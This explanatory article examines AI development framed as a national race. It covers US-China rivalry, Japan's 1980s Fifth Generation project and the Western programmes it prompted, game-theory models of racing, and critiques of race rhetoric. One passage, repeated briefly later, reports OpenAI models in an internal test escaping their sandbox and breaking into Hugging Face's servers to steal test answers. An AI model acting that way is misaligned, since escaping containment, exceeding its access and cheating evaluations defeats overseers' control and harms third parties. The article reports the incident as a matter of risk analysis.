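# AI development as a race between nations: Japan and other countries in arguments about competing AI projects

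## What it means to call AI development a race between nations

In an AI race, developers of artificial intelligence, or the states behind them, hurry because each expects to gain by being first. Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China, which it calls the superpowers. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, opens with the typical claim that the two are "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. Frontier projects, which lead such a contest, are efforts to build AI at least as capable as the best in the world. Some people expect these projects to end in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all fields that matter economically or strategically.

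AI safety researchers are interested in races because developers in a hurry have less time to be careful. A developer that spends three months testing a model gives its rivals three months to catch up. Researchers disagree about how much harm this causes, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable, since governments are most likely to misjudge each other during a long period of uncertainty about what a rival has built. The editors let each contributor decide what counted as a race, and the contributors did not settle on one definition.

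### One Chinese model, described twice

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. It beat the best public models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what a user sees. Moonshot also promised to make Kimi K3 open-weight, which means publishing its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it.

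National framing describes AI development as a contest that one's own country wins or loses. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It focuses on the gap between the two countries and treats safety rules mainly as something that could slow American companies while China speeds up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, drew the same lesson from the release of Kimi K3, saying it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warning about American regulation (Constantin, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, 2026).

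Global framing describes AI development as a source of risks and benefits that all countries share. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) took this view a week later. The London institute thought it was more pressing to ask what the new models could do, whoever made them. Its main example was an internal test in which models from the American company OpenAI found an unknown software flaw, escaped their sealed environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. The models ran on American chips in an American data centre, and a ban on Chinese models, which Washington was reportedly considering, would not have prevented the incident.

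Both camps could use the same evidence. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, reported that it performed well below the leading US models. That result reassures people who judge the race by the size of the US lead. The testers also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, which is a problem for every country.

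An argument can use cooperative language without being global. On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation", and China Daily's *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, appealed to the common good. But the editorial mainly praised the Chinese way of developing AI over the American one. A better test is whether the recommendation would still apply if the model had come from the other country. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written for Just Security by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, proposes safety standards for every model, American or foreign, which would pass this test. Its proposal to "go on offense" against Chinese developers through tighter export controls (legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners) plainly would not.

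### Who is doing the racing

Companies, rather than countries, train AI models, and they would compete with one another even without a foreign threat. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul also counts dozens of Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan, and finds that they compete as fiercely with one another as with American companies.

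Governments become involved when they back these companies with money, data centres, purchases or lighter rules, or restrict foreign competitors with export controls. The Washington think tank CSIS compares several such policies in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. The US government's July 2025 plan set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and promised to ease regulations that stood in the way. The European Union plans to build very large computing centres with industry. Japan's law to promote AI research and use, passed in May 2025, also lists international competitiveness among its aims, though CSIS finds Japan's policy more cooperative than the American one. Separate AI efforts that several governments back at the same time are called parallel national projects.

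A government goes a step further when it runs a project itself, setting the goal, paying for the work, directing the researchers and deciding when to stop. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the familiar example. In computing, Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s came fairly close. A state project need not be part of a race. Japan's Digital Agency, for example, plans a "Government AI" for office work across the ministries, which has little to do with beating China or the United States.

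Whether the race is between companies or between nations matters most when somebody proposes to slow down. Ordinary law could in principle solve the problem among companies within one country, because the government can order all of them to wait, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China, so a race between states needs an agreement that the states themselves choose to keep.

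### Who leads in December 2026

American companies lead AI development. Chinese companies, whose best models are mostly open-weight, are some months behind, and no other country has a developer at the frontier. In models of races, the leader is the competitor that is ahead and the laggard is the one behind.

The size of the gap depends on who measures it and how:

- The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. On that index every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
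- In spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American systems.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models between January and May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

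These numbers measure slightly different things, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open-weight. They also cover only models that outsiders can test. Still, they are broadly consistent with a lag of four to eight months, and the October figure suggests that Axios was too quick to say the American lead had ended.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter's account of the July release, ranks eight developers by the performance of their best models. Five have American owners and three are Chinese. Google DeepMind comes closest to representing another country because its headquarters are in London, but it belongs to Google. It ranked only seventh in July, yet by late November Gul counted Google among the three companies contesting the frontier, so the order within a country can change in a few months.

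The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, sits in data centres, whose size Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to a November 2026 comparison summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the Chinese site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit), draws 170 megawatts and cost about $6.4 billion. Together, these figures imply that Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

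Electricity explains only part of this. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18% of that power but 7% of the computing, so each megawatt there provides roughly two-fifths as much computing. The chips are the weak point. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's disadvantage to a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need and, increasingly, to the performance of each chip.

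Two sites are only a rough guide to two countries. In August Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report, based on a single unnamed source, that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. If that is right, China can build more than Horinger suggests. Chinese developers also stay within months of the frontier with far less hardware at a site like Horinger. American officials attribute some of that to smuggled chips and to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Whether or not they are right, a country's share of the world's compute does not directly determine its place in the ranking.

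### What first place might be worth

A six-month lead in AI could bring little more than higher sales. The more alarming race arguments rest on the assumption that it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all rivals. The usual reasoning is that very capable AI would speed up research, including AI research, until a small head start became an enormous advantage in power.

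It is doubtful that this could happen between nuclear-armed states. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender has many ways to hide or disperse its weapons. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to dominance may therefore still race or attack.

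A simple model from game theory shows why these beliefs matter. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once between restraint (slowing down to make AI safe) and racing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's payoff first. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters for the basic result.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
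| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides racing is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, because either side could go from 3 to 4 by racing.

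We can change one payoff so that racing against a restrained rival is worth 2, perhaps because the winner fears losing control of a system it built in a hurry.

| Trust dilemma | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. It has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and which one results depends on what each side expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is still worth 3*p* but racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better for A however much it trusts B.

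The more hostile a competitor is to its rival, the more it must trust the rival before holding back. In race models, "enmity" is how much worse off a competitor is when a rival succeeds safely than when the competitor itself succeeds. If A regards a world led by B as a disaster, and its payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −2, A must be more than 75% confident that B will also hold back before restraint makes sense.

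In a trust dilemma, it may be enough for each side to be able to check what the other is doing, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing. National framing tends to make people think of a prisoner's dilemma, because it treats winning alone as the best result. People who mainly fear an accident that would hurt everyone tend to have something like a trust dilemma in mind. Both games simplify the real situation, in which more than two developers choose repeatedly and from unequal positions.

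### The other countries, and Japan's five roles

Most states are not superpowers. Some, such as Japan, France, Canada and South Korea, are middle powers, which have substantial resources and influence but no frontier AI project. Several middle powers want sovereign AI, meaning models, chips and data centres that the state controls, to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. If some of them reached the frontier, the world would become more multipolar, with several comparably powerful AI developers or states.

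Japan is a useful country to follow through these arguments because it turns up in them in five roles:

- As a past rival, it alarmed American and European governments in the 1980s with the Fifth Generation project.
- As a possible extra competitor, it has the industry and the money to make people ask whether its current plans could add another project to the race.
- As a dependent ally, it relies heavily on AI models from American companies, which could raise their prices or withdraw access.
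- As a supplier, it makes equipment and materials that chip factories in other countries cannot easily replace.
- As a convenor, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process among the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, and CSIS describes its aim as rules that let countries with different values and legal systems work together.

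## How fear of Japan started national AI programmes in the 1980s

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer at an international conference in Tokyo. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had large computing programmes too, and their supporters often gave Japan as the reason. This race is over, unlike the present one with China, so historians can compare what the Western countries feared with what Japan was doing.

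### What MITI announced

MITI called its plan the Fifth Generation project. The earlier generations were machines built from vacuum tubes, then transistors, then ever denser integrated circuits. The fifth would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and people would use it through ordinary speech and writing. Committees chose these targets in well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a digest of the project's own accounts by an American scientist in Tokyo. In 1982 the ministry and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, began with about forty young engineers on loan for three years from Japan's leading computer companies.

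ICOT based its plans on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules instead of the steps the machine must take, and the machine searches for the answer. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and there is a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The machine can then find Yumi's grandmother without any instructions for finding grandmothers. Each application of a rule is one logical inference. A hard question may need millions of inferences, and many don't depend on one another, so ICOT planned to spread the work over many processors running at the same time. Its target was a prototype with a thousand processors that together made between 100 million and one billion inferences a second. The first machine on its schedule, which handled one inference at a time, was supposed to make 30,000 a second.

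The researchers started with Prolog, a logic language from France and Britain, but it had no way to express parallel computations. An ICOT researcher, Ueda, designed a replacement called GHC, and the institute built its hardware and software around a language based on GHC. The project's own summary describes this as its most important achievement.

The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype, and MITI later added an eleventh year. The first stage cost about ¥8 billion and the second about ¥22 billion. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the final total at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar. Kahaner also gives a total of about ¥54 billion, all of it from MITI. The yen was much weaker in the early 1980s, so the same sum was worth fewer dollars when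 the project began.

### How a research plan became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had advised the Japanese planners and gave a keynote at the Tokyo conference, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey's (2018) history of the period, Feigenbaum then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

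Garvey thinks the reason was money. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had cut its AI funding in the 1970s after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Feigenbaum wanted support for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists such as doctors and chemists. Funders who no longer believed AI researchers' promises might still pay to stop Japan from developing the technology first. Garvey relies partly on a 2007 interview in which Feigenbaum recalled that the people he needed to persuade were "quite interested, at the time, in the surge of Japan". That is good evidence that he saw an opportunity, but he may well have been sincerely alarmed too.

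In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth, so Japan, which had few natural resources, had to build a knowledge industry. They concluded that the Fifth Generation project was Japan's attempt to become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and warned that the United States risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" unless it started a large, concentrated project of its own. But Japan's need for a knowledge industry did not show that this particular project was a way to capture the world's, and ICOT had no plans for commercial products.

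Feigenbaum also took the case to Congress, telling a House committee in June 1983 that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing", according to *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019), a blog essay that draws on a history of the programme.

Journalists made the threat look bigger by confusing the Fifth Generation project with another project funded by MITI. This was an eight-year effort, begun in January 1982, to build a conventional supercomputer that could do ten billion arithmetic operations a second. That machine really might have taken sales from American manufacturers such as Cray. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, complained that much of the press coverage called both projects "the fifth generation".

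*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a sympathetic evaluation by Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who followed the project closely, describes how visiting officials reacted. The government delegations at the 1981 conference left believing that Japan might come to lead the world in computers, and also that it had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research. European companies and universities had little contact with each other at the time, even within one country, whereas a Japanese ministry had brought companies and academics together for two years of planning.

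Some AI researchers were unimpressed from the start. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, visited ICOT and asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, which the project's larger goals required, and was told that no one was. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he predicted that ICOT would succeed in building parallel logic machines, which was straightforward engineering, but would probably fail to make them intelligent in ten years, which needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. He also pointed out that ICOT's forty people were a tiny part of Japan's computer research. He wrote that Western scientists were using the project to spur on their governments, with "apocalyptic language" that suggested only one country's computer industry could survive. The American computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noted in his review of the book that leading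 American researchers had made nearly identical claims for their machines in 1958.

### What the other countries built

The American government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's plan for it, *Strategic Computing* (1983), came out on 28 October 1983 and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, starting with $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. ICOT, whose project had caused the alarm, spent about $62 million on its three-year first stage, even at Ishikawa's exchange rate, so DARPA planned to spend almost five times as much over the same length of time. DARPA wanted three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage battles at sea. Roland and Shiman's standard history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the extra spending at $1 billion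 between 1983 and 1993.

American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a for-profit research consortium in Austin, Texas, with 13 member firms. Garvey places its formation within months of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, but the companies were already organising it in 1982, before the book came out, so the original cause could have been the Tokyo announcement but not the book.

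Britain launched the Alvey Programme in 1983. According to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986), it was named after John Alvey, a British Telecom executive who had led a government inquiry into how the country should respond to Japan. The programme had £350 million for five years, £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. Garvey gives a budget of $1.5 billion over five years for ESPRIT, the European Community's programme of joint research between companies and universities. Sweden founded a national institute of computer science in 1985, partly following ICOT's example.

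Adding Garvey's dollar figures for Alvey ($500 million) and ESPRIT to Roland and Shiman's for Strategic Computing gives about $3 billion, not counting MCC. This is roughly seven times what MITI spent. The comparison is loose, because some of the European money came from companies and the programmes covered more than AI, but the responses were clearly much larger than the Japanese project.

Supporters also used each programme to argue for the next. Garvey says that the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT, but it can't have been the only cause, because the European Community approved a pilot phase in December 1982, ten months before DARPA published its plan. In February 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technology R&D* described the Japanese, British, French and European programmes together for the US Congress.

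### What they got for the money

Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it had promised. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, explains where the plan failed. Expert systems of the early 1980s had around 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA's plan called for 30,000 rules and 12,000 applications a second. The faster computers arrived, but the software didn't improve with them, because nobody found a workable way to write down and organise expert knowledge on that scale. The self-driving vehicles were slow, and small changes in the road or scenery confused them.

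Other parts of the programme did better. It paid for much of the early work on parallel computers, which later became standard, and for speech recognition methods that were later used in commercial products. It also supported a service that turned researchers' chip designs into working chips within two months for a few hundred dollars. The military used a planning program called DART to organise logistics for the first Gulf War, and Roland and Shiman report that it saved the Pentagon more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. Victor Reis, who ran DARPA at the time, said that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending in a few months. Reis had an interest in saying so, and the savings in both claims could equally reflect how badly the Pentagon had planned its logistics before.

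MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, which began in 1984 as an attempt to write out everyday common sense by hand. McCarthy had found this subject missing in Tokyo. Cyc was still unfinished when it moved to its own company ten years later.

In Europe, the lasting change was in how people worked. Treleaven reports that joint research between companies and universities became the normal way to organise government funding. His university in London came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. This collaboration was an achievement, but it did not mean that Europe had caught up with Japan. Treleaven took part in this kind of research, so he was well placed to see its benefits but may have been less likely to dwell on its drawbacks.

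### How the Japanese project ended

ICOT built its parallel machines. The largest had 512 processors, about half the original goal, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The performance forecasts that Kahaner reproduces imply around 200,000 inferences a second per processor. At that rate, the machine would just reach the bottom of the target range if all 512 processors worked together perfectly, which they would rarely do. McCarthy's 1983 forecast held up well, since the engineering more or less succeeded but the project didn't achieve the intelligence it aimed for.

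In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The New York Times story on the offer, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described a bold effort "fizzling to a close" that had missed many of its goals and had produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. The industry had gone in another direction since 1982. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," Fuchi told the newspaper, and now the critics complained that he had not achieved such grand goals.

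The software was free but awkward to use, since most of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. After the main project closed in March 1993, MITI paid for two more years of work, largely to make the programs run on ordinary Unix computers.

Garvey argues that people who remember the project as a failure, as most do, judge it by an aim it never had. In his account it was the first large national AI project free from both military influence and corporate profit motives, and it was open, international and directed at public goods. American experts mistook it for an economic attack, then called it a failure when the attack didn't come. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, agree that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal". Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who reviewed the work for ICOT, conceded in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*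 (1992) that its economic impact so far made it a "total failure", but he thought it was too early to judge basic research that way.

There is good evidence that the project was open to foreign researchers. ICOT held its conferences and published a journal in English, and it welcomed foreign visitors. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) describes spending a year there on a grant from a visitors' programme that ICOT ran with the US National Science Foundation. MITI had also asked foreign institutes to take part from the beginning.

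The claim that the project had no competitive purpose is harder to accept in full. Its engineers came from Japanese computer companies and went back to them. Treleaven, who admired the project, counted among its successes that its committees and conferences gathered information from around the world and passed it quickly to Japanese companies. *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue's more recent account from the University of Tokyo, still describes the project as an effort to overtake the American industry. Western observers also had some reason for suspicion, since Japan had recently taken car and semiconductor markets from Western companies.

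Garvey is probably right about what ICOT did, but it is less clear that he is right about everything MITI hoped it would lead to. His complaint about a double standard is convincing either way. American experts called the Fifth Generation a failure because it didn't produce thinking machines, but few of them judged Strategic Computing, MCC, Alvey or ESPRIT by that standard, though none of the four produced thinking machines either.

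### A cause or an excuse?

The Western programmes seem to have differed in how far they were reactions to Japan, although the usual account describes them simply as reactions. *Project START*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, lists MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as responses to "Japan's challenge".

Britain offers the strongest evidence that fear of Japan affected a national programme. John Alvey's inquiry was set up to decide how to respond to Japan, and the British programme borrowed the Japanese way of organising research. British officials could have put more effort into working with the Japanese, an option they had sent a mission to Tokyo to explore in October 1981.

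Strategic Computing looks much more like a plan that existed before its justification. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already had the idea of developing chips, computers and AI software together. Roland and Shiman credit the agency's director, Robert Cooper, with connecting Kahn's idea to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Their chapter titles call Kahn "Visionary" and Cooper "Salesman". The executive summary of DARPA's plan doesn't mention Japan. It cites unpredictable enemies and overloaded commanders, reasons that would have applied even if MITI had never held its conference. However, the plan's subtitle begins with "New-Generation Computing Technology", which is almost ICOT's name.

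Later events also suggest that Japan was only part of the motive. When machine intelligence proved unattainable, DARPA's managers dropped it as a goal, kept the parts that worked and continued under the name "high performance computing". They would have had little reason to do this if their only aim had been to match ICOT.

Fear of Japan probably made the American programme bigger and brought it forward, but had little effect on its content. The size of the effect is uncertain because military research budgets were rising anyway and nobody can say what Congress would have funded without the scare. Many computer scientists were glad of the help. Gaines observed at the time that Japan's reputation was "legitimating much related research in the West", and Garvey quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "we've got the money".

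The people who knew most about AI would also receive the money if governments became alarmed about Japan, and politicians had few other experts to consult. Nobody had to lie for this fear to lead to national AI programmes. ICOT's plans were public, and McCarthy learned how small the project was by going there and asking.

### Fear of Japan then and of China now

Garvey returned to the subject in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), which draws lessons from the 1980s for the United States and China. Kerry McInerney, a scholar of AI and race, argues that American talk of an AI arms race with China reuses ideas from the panic about Japan, and that those ideas go back to the "Yellow Peril", the old Western fear of being overrun by people from Asia. She calls the current version the "Yellow Techno-Peril".

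McInerney identifies two habits that have carried over. One is to describe the rival as a different civilisation instead of a competitor with ordinary economic and political interests, which makes cooperation seem hopeless. The other is to treat people of Asian descent as agents of a foreign state. In 1982 two Detroit autoworkers who blamed Japan for lost jobs beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death. McInerney discusses the killing alongside the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

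Her evidence shows that this language exists, but not how common it is. She found articles through daily news alerts for phrases such as "China US AI competition", which were bound to return stories about rivalry, and then chose the relevant ones to read closely. The China Initiative also covered espionage in general, so it is hard to know how much of it came from fear about AI.

The comparison with Japan also has limits. The main one, which McInerney acknowledges, is that Japan was a democracy and a military ally of the United States. The worst outcome Feigenbaum and McCorduck described was economic decline, so it is odd, looking back, that the largest American response was a programme for military vehicles and battle management. China is a military rival, so American officials have to consider that it might use AI against them in ways nobody expected of Japan.

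China is also a much stronger competitor in AI than Japan was. ICOT began with forty researchers and no products, while Chinese companies already release models close to the frontier. Garvey himself wrote in 2018 that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it". He pointed to Beijing's published aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its policy of combining military and civilian research.

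Hurrying also carries different risks now. Governments that overreacted in the 1980s wasted some money but got useful computers and research networks. An expert system with 2,000 rules could give bad advice, but it couldn't break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did in 2026.

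## How race language shapes policy, and whether it is accurate

Feigenbaum and the other Americans who warned about Japan in the 1980s mainly feared economic decline. People who warn about China now often fear that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Politicians of both American parties talk this way, and the talk has helped justify export controls, military spending and lighter safety rules. Critics say it misrepresents what China is doing and gives AI companies an excuse to avoid regulation.

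### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of the argument in his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought superintelligence would decide who held military and economic power, and he feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. Because he thought China could still win the race, he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes that line to sum up the view it criticises. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to spend on the order of a trillion dollars on data centres and electricity.

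He also made a safety argument, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this argument before criticising it. If American developers were two years ahead of everyone else when their AI began to improve itself, they could stop for a year to make sure the system was safe and still finish first, which they could not do with a lead of two months. On this view, people who worry about safety should want the United States to go faster now so that it can slow down later. Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

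In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

The argument is most often made against pausing AI development. Vice President JD Vance has said that if America stopped to deal with safety, "we" might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chinese developers are roughly four to eight months behind, so a more sober version of the argument is that if American companies alone stopped for a year, Chinese companies would probably take the lead. The dangerous systems would still exist, and Americans would have less say over them.

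That is a good argument against a long pause by one side, but not against a pause by both, and it doesn't show that anyone should speed up.

Aschenbrenner's argument supports speeding up only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) A government that thinks like this would use its lead to get further ahead instead of working on safety.

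Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in the plan. For it to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could protect the country from a dictator abroad, but it could also help a would-be dictator in America.

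### What the language has helped to justify

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces American fear of China's AI progress to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021, a commission led by former Google head Eric Schmidt told Congress that the United States was unprepared and asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible lead.

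On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some safety reporting. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order. The administration then loosened export controls on chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which requires selling American technology abroad.

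One US administration cited the AI race as a reason to keep American chips from China, and the next cited it as a reason to sell them there. Talk of a race pushes governments to act quickly, but the policy they choose depends on what officials think the prize is. Officials who think it is superintelligence have reason to withhold chips, while those who think it is market share have reason to export them.

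The language has had a steadier effect on regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay by two law professors for the legal site Lawfare, quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Democrats use the language too. At a Senate hearing cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Cruz said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

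### How common it is

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has tried to measure how often the press describes AI as a contest. In its first study, it searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, and sorted each mention of a contest by purpose. Most writers used the idea to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the idea itself. The Americans most often linked with calls for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

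In the second study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They then checked the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI for four ways of talking about it.

| Way of describing AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
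| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four, but about 97% of the articles used none of them. Competition's share of AI articles peaked in 2015.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often journalists described a contest between countries. The researchers' software looked for "AI" within 20 characters of a term like "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry", so it missed race language that used other words and picked up plenty of ordinary business rivalry. Competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation, and PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 occurrences. The study also ends two years before ChatGPT's release.

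Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied a more recent but smaller sample, 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. A race was one of four dominant images. Companies always used it in the same way, while advocates and academics switched between many images. Stone didn't repeat CSET's count, so comparing the two studies can't show whether race talk has grown, though political speeches since 2024 give that impression.

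### Is there a finish line?

The White House's 2025 AI plan compared the contest with the space race. Arbel and Tokson respond that the space race had a clear endpoint, the Moon landing, and AI has none. A country that leads in March can fall behind by June. To win permanently, it would have to use its temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its rival's ability to do AI research or threaten its rival into submission. They think politicians who want this should say so, because most people don't understand "winning the race" to mean a war.

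They also argue that a leader can't keep its discoveries to itself. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If knowledge spreads like this, a leader that speeds up its own progress also speeds up its rivals' progress.

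Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. But they argue that those leads rest on factories, huge investment and skills that nobody can learn from a paper, whereas AI researchers publish, change jobs and sell access to their models.

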